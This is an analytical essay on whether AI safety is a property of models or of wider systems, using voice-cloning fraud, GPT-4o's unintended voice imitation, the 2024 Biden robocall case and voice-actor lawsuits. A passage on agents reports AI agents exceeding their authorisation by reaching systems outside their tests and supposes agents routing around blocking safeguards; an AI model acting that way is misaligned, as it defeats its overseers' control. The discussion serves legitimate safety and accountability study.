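Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the argument to AI models in general. They start with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input, and the email's text is harmless, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

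Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples work similarly. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask a model are about synthetic biology in general. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This might even work better than lying. In research they cite, true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

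A speech generator usually has even less context than a chatbot. It receives a recording and a line such as "Grandma, I've had an accident", which could be meant for a scam or a radio play, but no information about who will hear the result.

Even a model as smart as a human can lack the facts it needs to tell what someone is using it for. A voice actor who received the same line by email, with a note saying it was for a play, would probably read it too. One reader objected, in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that it is hard to call a model as smart as a human and also say that it can't discern what another human is using it for. That objection works better against a system that makes the phone call itself, because it hears the grandmother ask which hospital and offer to send money, context that a text-to-speech program lacks.

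Safety engineers have long given priority to the context in which a system is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Safety work on the most advanced AI models is typically upstream, meaning that researchers examine what a model can do, such as explain how to make a bomb, regardless of its eventual use.

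Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim mainly about misuse. They think it also applies to many cases of bias, accidents and other failures, but less strongly. They name two kinds of output that are a problem whatever anyone does with them: sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted material. They originally also listed sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because society would lose much less from this than from blocking all emails.

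A model can't tell whether the owner of a voice has consented either, so what matters is how much people would lose if it refused to clone any voice. They would lose more than if it refused to make nude images, since some patients depend on a clone to talk in something like their own voice, but much less than if it refused to write emails.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to the essay that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, as Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and training models for safety has some use. They disagree more about the default. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse outside the model, while O'Keefe wants people to decide case by case.

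*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, maintains that AI models cannot be safe in isolation. But it also suggests building simpler models instead of using general-purpose AI for many safety-critical purposes, which implies that the choice of model still matters.

### One loss and two ways to prevent it

In this simplified example, a thief tries to get into bank accounts by telephone. His speech generator may or may not be able to clone a voice, and the bank may or may not accept a voice as proof of identity. He has a recording of every customer, a clone always works at a bank that accepts voices, and he has no other way in.

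| | The bank accepts a voice as proof | The bank does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The generator can clone a voice** | Loss | No loss |
| **The generator cannot clone a voice** | No loss | No loss |

Suppose the thief tries one account at each of 100 banks. The cloned voice causes a loss at every bank that accepts a voice as proof of identity, whether that is 90 banks or 10. The generator is the same in both cases, so testing it can't show how many losses to expect.

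Knowing that a speech generator cannot clone voices is enough to predict that it will cause no losses through cloned voices, however many banks would accept them. Lacking an ability can rule out the harms that require it, while having the ability only makes them possible. Testers have to be sure that the ability is really missing, which is difficult if users can retrain the model. Other harms also remain possible, such as hoax bomb threats, which work in any voice.

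The table also casts doubt on the last step of the argument. In the example, removing cloning from the generator prevents every loss, even though nobody could have predicted the number of losses by studying the generator. So changing the model can be enough to prevent a harm that couldn't have been predicted from it.

The conclusion holds only if the thief can get another generator that clones voices, or if removing the ability would harm honest users too much. Both are plausible in 2026, when capable cloning models are free to download and narrators and patients have good reasons to use them. But both depend on the current supply of models and the demand for them, which could change. If only one company could clone voices, changing its model might well be enough.

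Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technology. With some colleagues, they found that openly released models added little risk from the automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk from the creation of sexual images without consent. In the bank example, the ability to clone voices caused 90 losses in the first model, but it causes no additional losses in a second model if the thief already has the first.

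Judging a speech generator by what it adds to those already available is sensible for one release, but it can mislead when applied to many in a row. Each generator after the first adds little by itself, but once there are several, withdrawing any one of them makes no difference, and each vendor can truthfully say so. Generators also differ in price, speed and quality, so a new one may make theft possible for people who could not manage it with the old one.

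### Why the model has no fixed share

The percentages of the 90 losses due to the generator and to the banks can't be shares of one total, because every loss depended on both. There would have been no losses without cloning, and none if the banks had refused to accept voices. By that reasoning, each accounts for 100 percent of the losses, which adds up to 200 percent.

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes causes of this sort. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Nor was it necessary for a fire, since an overturned stove could have started one. It was a cause because it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to burn the house down, but would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls such a cause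 an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

A voice clone fits the definition well. It can't empty an account without a thief, a customer with money and a bank that accepts a voice as proof of identity. Together, the four are enough to empty it, but this combination fails without the clone. Theft doesn't require this combination, because a thief could bribe an employee instead.

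Mackie also noted that people look for causes against a background they take for granted. This explains why two competent investigators can disagree about the cause of a theft without either being wrong about what happened. A bank's security team can't do anything about the world's speech generators, so it treats them as background and blames the login. A vendor's safety team treats the banks as background and blames the clone.

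The biologist Richard Lewontin made a related point about genes and environments in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men lay bricks for a wall, you can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Statisticians can still calculate how much of the variation in an outcome goes with each factor, but Lewontin warned that the answer holds only for the mix of genes and environments they studied.

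The bank example can show how large this effect is. Suppose that a proportion *p* of thieves have a generator that can clone voices, a proportion *q* of banks accept voices, and each thief tries one bank at random. A proportion *pq* of attempts then cause a loss, and the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much it differs from one attempt to the next, is *pq*(1 − *pq*). The generator accounts for *p*(1 − *p*)*q*² of this variance and the bank for *q*(1 − *q*)*p*². The remaining *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) can be attributed only to their combination. If half the thieves can clone voices, the results are as follows.

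| | 90 of 100 banks accept voices | 10 of 100 banks accept voices |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that end in a loss | 45% | 5% |
| Variation that goes with the generator | 82% | 5% |
| Variation that goes with the bank | 9% | 47% |
| Variation that goes with the combination | 9% | 47% |

The generator's share drops from 82 percent to 5 percent, although no generator has changed. A researcher who concluded from first-year data that speech generators were responsible for four-fifths of the problem would be badly wrong in the second year. The bank's share rises from 9 percent to 47 percent, yet the variation associated with the bank is 0.0225 in both columns. Its share grows only because the variation associated with the generator shrinks from 0.2025 to 0.0025.

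The narrower question of how many losses a particular change would prevent in particular circumstances still has a definite answer. Removing cloning prevents 90 losses in one world and 10 in the other. Anyone choosing between measures needs that number, and calculating it requires information about both the generator and the banks.

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar position from the study of accidents. They hold that an accident arises from a combination of factors and may have no single root cause. They consider tested properties of a model, such as benchmark scores and resistance to unusual inputs, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They also warn that treating a large model as a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions that went into it.

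### When an assistant copies its user

The bank example favours the sociotechnical claim because it includes a thief and a weak login. A fairer test would use harms that seem to come from the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that could hold a spoken conversation, describes one of the clearest. During testing, the model occasionally began imitating the voice of the person talking to it. In a recording OpenAI published, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

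Nobody had asked for this or was trying to misuse the model. It probably happened because such models learn to continue a sequence of sound. The user's voice is part of that sequence, so more of the same voice is one plausible continuation. Zero-shot cloning uses the same mechanism deliberately.

Examining the model was the right way to find this problem. Testers could notice the model copying people's voices without permission even if they knew nothing about the people or institutions it might affect, and the copying could happen wherever people used the model. The premise that a model does harm in some settings and not in others is therefore much weaker for a failure like this.

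OpenAI's remedy for unintended voice imitation was only partly in the model. The company trained the model to answer in a few preset voices made with actors. It also added a separate program that compared the output with the chosen voice and ended the conversation if they differed. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice, and about one in 20 of its alarms was false. According to the system card, unintended imitation remained a weakness of the model, so safety depended on the separate program, and anyone who received the model alone would not have had that protection.

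The setting also affects how serious the failure is. A user alone at home hears a few seconds of their own voice, which is unpleasant but soon over. In a hypothetical recorded call to an insurance company, the same few seconds could sound like the customer agreeing to something. This suggests that testing the model can show how often the failure happens, but assessing the harm requires knowing who else hears the output.

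### Harms in the making of a model

Another harm that arises close to the model comes from its training data. If a company trains a speech generator on an actor's recordings without permission, it has wronged the actor before anybody uses the product. Changing the product's settings later cannot undo this, although the actor may lose more work as more people use the product. Sampling the generator's outputs might not reveal the problem, because a stock voice that blends many speakers may not sound like any of them. An investigator would have to examine the recordings and the contracts.

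"The model alone" can mean more than the model's outputs. *Evaluating the social impact of generative AI systems in systems and society* lists seven things that evaluators can examine in a system before it has a particular use, including bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of moderating data and content. Several of these can involve harm even if the developer never releases the system.

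### Unequal quality across accents

Unequal performance is probably the most common harm near the model in speech generation. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, expected it because training recordings are likely to over-represent some voices and dialects. Researchers had already documented such gaps in speech recognition software, but Rauh and colleagues found no tool for measuring them in speech generators in a review that ended in December 2023. Michel and colleagues found gaps between English accents in 2025, which suggests that the expectation was right.

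Much of the gap in clone quality between accents comes from the model. A tester can record speakers with different accents under the same conditions, clone their voices, generate the same text with each clone, and compare how closely the clones resemble the speakers and what errors they contain. If the clones are consistently worse for one group, the developer has a problem to fix in the model, and it would be evasive to reply that harms arise from interactions between people and machines.

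But the measurement can go wrong for reasons outside the generator. Testers often count errors by having a speech recogniser transcribe the output. Rauh and colleagues warn that such transcription can be systematically biased. If the recogniser transcribes an accent poorly, the tester may attribute its mistakes to the generator. A transcript also omits much of what matters in a voice, such as sarcasm, and it can't show that the voice belongs to someone who never agreed to its use. A clone that replaced a speaker's accent with a more common one could even get a better error score.

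Deciding what to measure also takes knowledge of people's circumstances. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical program meant to identify the patients who most needed care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A test of how well the program predicted costs would have missed the problem, because the mistake was using cost to measure illness. Similarly, the average likeness score across all speakers can be excellent while a minority get clones that their families would not recognise.

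The gap in clone quality between accents is a property of the model, but how much harm it does also depends on what the speaker needs the voice for. A podcaster with an unusual accent can record the episode herself if the clone is bad, while someone about to lose their speech to illness may have to use a bad clone for years.

### What tests of a model can reach

Hutiri and colleagues address some of these differences by dividing harms into testable and non-testable, depending on whether they show in a model's outputs. They note that the usual test for speech generators is to ask listeners for ratings, which are subjective and often unreliable. The harms they list as non-testable often affect society at large and take a long time to appear, as when false recordings gradually reduce trust in public information.

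The description fits the loss of public trust better than financial loss, which is also on the list. A fraud victim loses money immediately, and her bank statement records the amount. The loss is non-testable only in the sense that nobody can find it in the audio. The term "non-testable" is also misleading because researchers can study such harms in other ways, such as playing cloned voices to volunteers or asking a bank to test them on its own login system.

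*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) offers a more helpful scheme, with three layers of evaluation, each covering more context than the last. Capability evaluation examines the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens to people who use the system or encounter its output. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the larger systems around it, such as the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

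Their example is misinformation. A capability test can show how often a system produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels its output as synthetic, so finding out requires studying readers. Whether false statements damage public knowledge depends on things like fact-checkers and trusted institutions. For telephone fraud with cloned voices, the layers lead to questions like these.

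| Layer | Question about fraud with cloned voices | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How closely does the clone match the speaker, and how short a recording does it need? | Automated scoring and listener ratings |
| Human interaction | How often do people believe a clone of a relative during a stressful call? | An experiment with volunteers who agreed to take part |
| Systemic impact | How much money do people lose, and do they stop trusting genuine calls? | Bank records, complaints and repeated surveys |

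The answers may conflict, since a more natural voice is an improvement in the top row but may be a hazard in the middle one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes the similar point that AI systems are often most dangerous when they appear competent while weakening people's scepticism.

Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers, and evaluators don't need to finish one before starting another. The boundaries between layers are gradual. When a tester tries to make a vendor's product clone a stranger's voice, the result depends partly on the product's capability and partly on how much effort a person would need to make. The layers also affect each other. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data can affect what the system does. A technical change can also shift a harm from one group to another. Weidinger and colleagues report that filters against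 toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of what some groups write.

Most evaluation in 2023 focused on the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) classified 85.6 percent of the evaluations they found as capability tests, 9.1 percent as studies of human interaction and 5.3 percent as studies of systemic impact. Only four evaluations covered audio of any kind. Rauh and colleagues extended the search to more than 200 evaluations and also found only four that tested audio output.

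These counts are almost three years old, so they can't show how much testing of speech generators happens today. But in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) still judged evaluation of generative AI insufficient for understanding how systems perform where people use them.

The percentages are also weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Developers need to repeat a capability test for every new model, while one good study of how frightened people react to a familiar voice might stay useful for several generations of models. A healthy field could therefore have many more tests of capability than studies of people. The figure of four was more worrying, because it meant that evaluators had hardly examined speech on any layer.

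In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that testers should find out what attackers have become able to do, so that others have time to prepare. They think it is pointless to ask whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. For speech, a useful warning might be that cheap software can now pose convincingly as a relative in a ten-minute conversation.

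Narayanan and Kapoor prefer outsiders to do this work because developers have an incentive to avoid it. A developer can train a model to stop giving dangerous answers, but if it finds that the model is good at fraud because it is excellent at ordinary conversation, there is nothing to fix. The developer must then either cancel the product or knowingly release something that criminals can use.

### Whether an AI agent is an actor

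Speech generators have mostly been tools that people use, but some systems now place calls and decide what to say. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, might also decide whom to call. When Hutiri and colleagues excluded AI systems as responsible entities in 2024, nearly all the recorded incidents involved a person who had typed the words or chosen the target.

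The exclusion is harder to take for granted after 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do, in some cases by reaching computer systems outside the tests they were supposed to be taking. These disclosures undermine the assumption that software stays within the task a person gives it, though they don't show that a speech generator has defrauded anyone on its own initiative. If a safeguard blocks one way of delivering a message, an agent that is pursuing a goal and can make phone calls might look for another.

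The word "actor" can mean several things, and agents fit some of those meanings better than others. They adjust to what happens and try alternatives when an approach fails, which is a good reason to draw them in a diagram as controllers with their own feedback loops. Whether they have interests is much less clear. An agent may exceed its authority because its instructions were vague or because its training rewarded results regardless of how it got them, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Agents are also hard to hold answerable, because they have no money to compensate a victim and punishing them would mean little.

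It is most practical to treat agents as actors when predicting behaviour and as technical subsystems when deciding who is responsible for it. This keeps what is right in the exclusion by Hutiri and colleagues. If an agent counted as a responsible entity, the company that gave it a telephone line and a list of numbers could easily shift the blame to it.

Some researchers would object to focusing on the agent at all. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI", especially when they distract people from how components interact in real systems. *Engineering a Safer World*, which corresponds to a talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference 2026, instead applies systems thinking to loss of control over AI itself, starting from the lesson that safety is a property of the system. This seems the better approach, because an agent that exceeds its authority does so through access and permissions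 that somebody gave it. But two agents with the same access may behave very differently, and we can find that out only by studying the agents.

Agents also make an assumption in the bank example unrealistic, namely that the thief tries each bank once and so cannot concentrate on the weak ones. If the number of banks that accept voices fell from 90 to 10, a human thief might eventually work out which ten were left and direct all his calls there. An agent could find them in an afternoon by telephoning all 100. Losses would then fall by much less than the table predicts, because the agent could find places to use the generator harmfully without a person choosing them.

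## Responsibility when many actors contribute

Listing everything that contributed to a harm does not settle who is responsible for it. A courier who delivers a forged cheque contributes to the fraud, but few people would blame her if she had no reason to suspect anything. Her employer might still have to compensate the victim if the law makes companies pay for what their staff do. The bank may be best placed to prevent similar frauds by changing its procedures, even if it did nothing wrong.

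"Responsible" can mean at least four things. Someone is causally responsible if the harm would not have happened without what they did. Moral blame also requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were helping with, and that they could have refused. Legal liability depends on what rules exist and what somebody can prove. The duty to prevent a recurrence falls on whoever can make one less likely without unreasonable burden. People often confuse these meanings, for example when they argue that a company that broke no law has no reason to change.

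### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands, which is still the usual name for it.

Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what each contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. On his account, officials can't clear themselves just by saying that someone else would have done the same, and ignorance is a poor excuse when they ought to have found out. He rejected two common alternatives. One holds whoever is at the top of the hierarchy responsible, but that person may have known little about a decision that subordinates shaped. The other holds the organisation as a whole responsible,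 and so treats the official who designed a bad policy much like the one who typed it up.

The problem of many hands is harder with speech generators because the contributors are strangers to one another. The officials Thompson described worked in the same government, which had records, a hierarchy and a minister who could be made to resign. A voice vendor and a telephone company may never have heard of each other, and nobody is in charge of both.

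### A president's voice on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for the November election, implying that they couldn't vote in both. The caller ID showed a number belonging to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign urging voters to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

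The case is unusually easy to follow because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, obtained the participants' emails and texts. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. He received two versions of the audio at 10:13. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls.

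| Actor | Contribution | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script and chose the voice, the false number, the voters and the time | $6 million FCC fine; acquittal on all criminal charges; civil judgment of $7,500 for each of three voters |
| The acquaintance, a street magician | Made the audio for $150 | None in the FCC's order or the civil suit |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the cloning software | None in the FCC's order or the civil suit |
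| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, under common ownership | Placed the calls | Civil settlement with a compliance plan that a court can enforce |
| Lingo Telecom | Put some of the calls onto the telephone network | $1 million settlement with the FCC; dismissal of the civil claims |

### The consultant

Kramer is the easiest of these actors to blame. He planned every part of the deception and said he did it deliberately. He defended himself by saying he wanted to expose a danger, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to reveal its flaws. But a security tester normally has permission, and Kramer's behaviour afterwards does not look like an attempt to warn anyone. He sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and told him that nobody could trace them. He admitted his part only after the magician went to the press, a month after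 the calls.

The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, which American law forbids when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the violations were so serious. The offence does not depend on what the message says, so Kramer would have been just as liable if he had hired a human mimic.

State prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for 13 people who had received the call (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). By the trial, 11 of each remained. Kramer admitted organising the calls and told the jurors that they were a warning about AI. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Juries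 do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which part of the prosecution's case the jurors doubted.

Kramer then lost the civil suit. The League of Women Voters, which helps citizens to register and vote, and three voters had sued him and the three companies in March 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not prevent the suit from succeeding, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and the plaintiffs only had to show that their account was more likely true than not. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, and the magistrate judge recommended tripling the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendations.

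All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. The damages were for calls that broke telephone and election law. If we measured Kramer's responsibility only by the harm these three people suffered, we would find very little, which seems wrong given what he was trying to do.

The court also treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without testing them, because Kramer never took part in the case. It assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the section of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters, a question on which other courts disagree.

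None of these liabilities depended on the use of AI. Federal telephone law already covered recorded messages, and the state laws cover political calls that hide who paid for them or misrepresent where they come from. This helped the plaintiffs, but it also meant that nobody had to decide what the makers of the voice owed anyone.

### The magician and the vendor

The magician's contribution took little effort but had a large effect. In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), the FCC commissioner remarked that the recording had required only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. Kramer later said the magician had not known how Kramer would use it.

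That is a partial excuse. The magician had the script, so he knew he was making the president appear to tell Democrats not to vote on Tuesday. He might not have known that the recording would reach thousands of voters the next evening, since a consultant could also want such a clip for a demonstration or a joke. By Thompson's standard, his responsibility depends largely on whether he should have asked what it was for. Coming forward counts in his favour, but it doesn't change what he knew when he made the recording on the Saturday.

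ElevenLabs was further from the calls. The FCC named its software as the tool the magician used, based on an audio analysis by the security company Pindrop and his own account to NBC News. The company's causal contribution is fairly clear, even though Kramer could probably have found another tool or a good mimic.

The public record contains less about blame. The FCC did not examine what ElevenLabs knew or what checks it had in place, and the plaintiffs did not sue the company. The FCC's order also does not describe how the magician got the software to imitate Biden, so the fact that a clone got through is not enough to infer negligence. Nor is the lack of scrutiny evidence that the company behaved well.

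Deciding who should help prevent future harm is easier than assigning blame for past harm. A vendor that runs its software on its own servers handles both the voice sample and the script before any audio exists, so it can intervene earlier than any telephone company. The vendor therefore has a reason to act against the next impersonation of a president, whether or not it deserved any blame for this one.

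### The companies that carried the calls

Voice Broadcasting sent the calls and, with Kramer's permission, added a closing sentence that told listeners to call the false number if they wanted no more messages. Annoyed voters therefore began to ring the former party chair, who was out at dinner and had received ten calls from strangers by about eight o'clock. The former chair, one of the victims, was also among the people who did most to repair the damage, going home and spending that evening and the whole of the next day correcting the misinformation.

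Kramer said that the company, too, had known nothing, but its staff had handled the audio file. Either somebody there heard the president asking Democrats not to vote and went ahead, or the company was willing to send almost 10,000 political messages without listening to them. The FCC's account doesn't establish which. Both possibilities weaken the excuse of ignorance, although the first would be much worse.

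In court, Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that they had not "initiated" the calls, as The National Law Review reported. Kramer had not dialled any of the numbers either, so this could have been a textbook case of many hands. But under existing law, a person initiates a call by taking the steps needed to place it physically, and someone can also be liable for calls that their agents place. In March 2025, the court refused to dismiss the claims against the companies, according to Free Speech For People (2025), the group representing the plaintiffs. The magistrate judge later found Kramer liable for what the companies had done on his behalf, which did not need to reduce the companies' own liability.

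The two companies settled before trial. In the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), which awards no damages, they acknowledged that the call had the potential to intimidate voters and agreed to a compliance plan. Clients must sign a statement for each number they want to display, and software must check that the number belongs to that client. An employee must listen to the message before the calls go out. If the employee finds a false number or a threatening message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse further business from the client and alert the authorities.

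This is probably the most useful result of the case, because the duty falls on people who can stop a similar campaign before it starts. The companies promised to train staff to recognise deceptive messages, but a recording in an unfamiliar voice might sound ordinary. The plan also binds only these companies, so the next consultant can use a different one.

Lingo had the least to do with the content of the message. The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for breaking its rules on caller ID authentication, then accepted $1 million and Lingo's promise to better check its customers and the companies that pass calls to it. The civil claims ended without costs or fees to either side, according to the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025).

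The people most to blame are not always the ones who pay. A carrier that never chose the message agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer, who wrote it, had refused to pay the FCC's fine by December 2025, when Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he also planned to defy the civil judgment. Companies that depend on a regulator's goodwill are easier to collect from than an individual who won't cooperate, which makes them tempting targets even when someone else deserves more of the blame.

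### The regulator

The FCC was also one of the actors, although people tend to see a regulator as outside the system it regulates. It could not screen the calls in advance, but it could trace them afterwards through each company's records. Lingo identified Life, and Life identified Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal calls and told other carriers that they could block Lingo's traffic if it did not act within 48 hours, which was a serious threat to a telephone company.

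Two days later the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. Kramer claimed that such rules would never have changed without him. This is doubtful, since the FCC had opened its proceeding on AI and robocalls in 2023, before he sent any.

The court's order against Kramer shows another difficulty in preventing a recurrence. The plaintiffs wanted a general ban on breaking the relevant laws. The magistrate judge thought this too vague to enforce, so she recommended a list of specific acts that Kramer may not commit anywhere in the United States. For example, he may not use an automated dialling system to send election messages that misrepresent what someone said, unless that person has consented. The order protects voters from him only if he obeys it or someone catches him again.

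### Voice actors against a vendor

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued the vendor, Lovo, which sells synthetic voices. They had sold recordings to anonymous buyers through the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020, and they say those buyers worked for Lovo. According to their complaint, the buyers told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research and told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo then allegedly sold clones of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lehrman and Sage discovered Lehrman's clone when they heard it on a podcast.

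Lovo asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case. In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let some claims proceed and dismissed others.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Breach of the agreements made through Fiverr | Survived |
| Commercial use of a voice without written consent, under New York civil rights law | Survived |
| Deceptive practices and false advertising, under New York consumer law | Survived |
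| Copyright in Sage's original recordings, which Lovo allegedly used in its own promotion | Survived |
| Copyright infringement by training the model | Failed, because the complaint did not explain it well enough |
| Copyright infringement by the clones' output | Failed, because copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound |
| False association and false advertising, under federal trademark law | Failed |

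The pattern makes sense given what each law protects. Copyright covers a particular recording, and trademark law covers signs that identify a product's source. Neither was designed to protect a voice as part of a person. The claims that did best concerned promises, consent and honest dealing, which are relations between people.

At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling did not establish that Lovo had done what the actors described. The decision against Kramer did not establish the allegations either, but that was because Kramer stayed away, whereas Lovo contested the case.

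If the allegations are right, responsibility is fairly easy to assign here, because the same company obtained the recordings, trained the model and sold the result. Fiverr provided the marketplace, and podcast producers used the voice, but the producers had no obvious reason to suspect that Kyle Snow was the voice of a real man who had never agreed to the job. Hutiri and colleagues' category of creators who cause harm in pursuit of profit fits this case well. The actors also allege that the wrong happened before any customer typed any text, so the vendor can't answer their complaint by blaming its users.

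### How different laws divide the duties

Both lawsuits relied mainly on laws older than voice cloning. Newer rules and proposals divide duties more deliberately, though in quite different ways.

| Rule | Toolmaker | Deployer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling of February 2024 | No duty | Must have the consent of the person called, unless an exemption applies | No duty |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Liable if the tool's main purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission | Liable for publishing a voice while knowing that its owner has not authorised the use | Liable on the same terms as the deployer |
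| NO FAKES bill | Would be liable for tools designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas | Would be liable for unauthorised replicas | Would have to remove replicas after a valid notice |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Must mark synthetic audio so that machines can detect it | Must disclose deepfakes | No duty in this article |

These rules also protect different people. The FCC's ruling protects whoever answers the telephone. It requires a company using a clone of Biden's voice to get consent from the people it calls, but not from Biden. The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill focus on the person whose voice is cloned, and Article 50 is mostly about what the audience knows.

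The FCC's ruling is also less secure than it was in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that district courts hearing civil cases need not accept the FCC's interpretation of the telephone law. A judge could now reach a different conclusion about AI voices, although they seem clearly to fit the term "artificial voice". The New Hampshire suit could succeed either way because the message was a recording.

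Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act took effect in July 2024. Its rule for toolmakers is unusual because it can apply to a company that never published a fake itself. But whether it applies depends heavily on the tool's main purpose or function. The rule would fit a website that offers ready-made clones of famous singers, while a general cloning service, which narrators and patients also use, could argue that its main function is lawful.

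The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. In the version introduced in Congress in April 2025, a living person could license their digital replica for no more than ten years at a time, and the licence would have to describe the intended uses. This would help with the old, open-ended contracts that have trapped some voice actors. It would do less for Lehrman and Sage, who say they never knowingly licensed a clone.

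Article 50 requires the provider of a speech generator to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and requires a deployer who uses it to make a deepfake to tell people that it is artificial. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. The Act does not count someone using AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer, so the duty to disclose does not cover some of the trolls and hoaxers in the incident databases. A professional like Kramer would have had to disclose the fake, but he would have been unlikely to do so, because the scheme depended on people believing it.

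### Whether talk of systems dilutes blame

One objection is that describing harm as the product of a system makes blame too easy to spread. If nearly everybody contributed, each party can truthfully say that it was only one of several. Developers stand to gain most from this, because they are usually far from the victim and can point to a user who behaved worse. But someone close to the harm can use the same language, as Kramer did when he presented himself as having exposed a weakness in the system and used his own conduct as evidence against everyone else.

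Hutiri and colleagues would reply that tracing a pathway helps to assign accountability and find gaps in it. Their framework includes a responsible entity for every incident, which widens the search without excusing the person at the centre. Finding one party at fault also does not reduce another's blame. If Voice Broadcasting had been careless, Kramer's plan would still have been just as deliberate.

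The New Hampshire case mostly supports this reply. The authorities looked beyond Kramer, which led to new duties for two calling companies and a carrier, and the court still held him liable on all four counts. If the authorities had looked only for the worst person involved, the companies might have kept accepting any number a client gave them.

The case also gives the objection some support, because neither the FCC's order nor the civil suit required the vendor to do anything. That gap came from laws about telephone calls, not from systems thinking, but Hutiri and colleagues' framework might not expose it. Under the framework, a vendor can count as only a facilitator, so an analyst would naturally name Kramer, who deployed ElevenLabs' software to do harm, as the responsible entity. A vendor could then cite the framework to argue that someone else was responsible. To remedy this, analysts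 could ask what each facilitator knew and could have changed, and record the answers alongside those for the main culprit.

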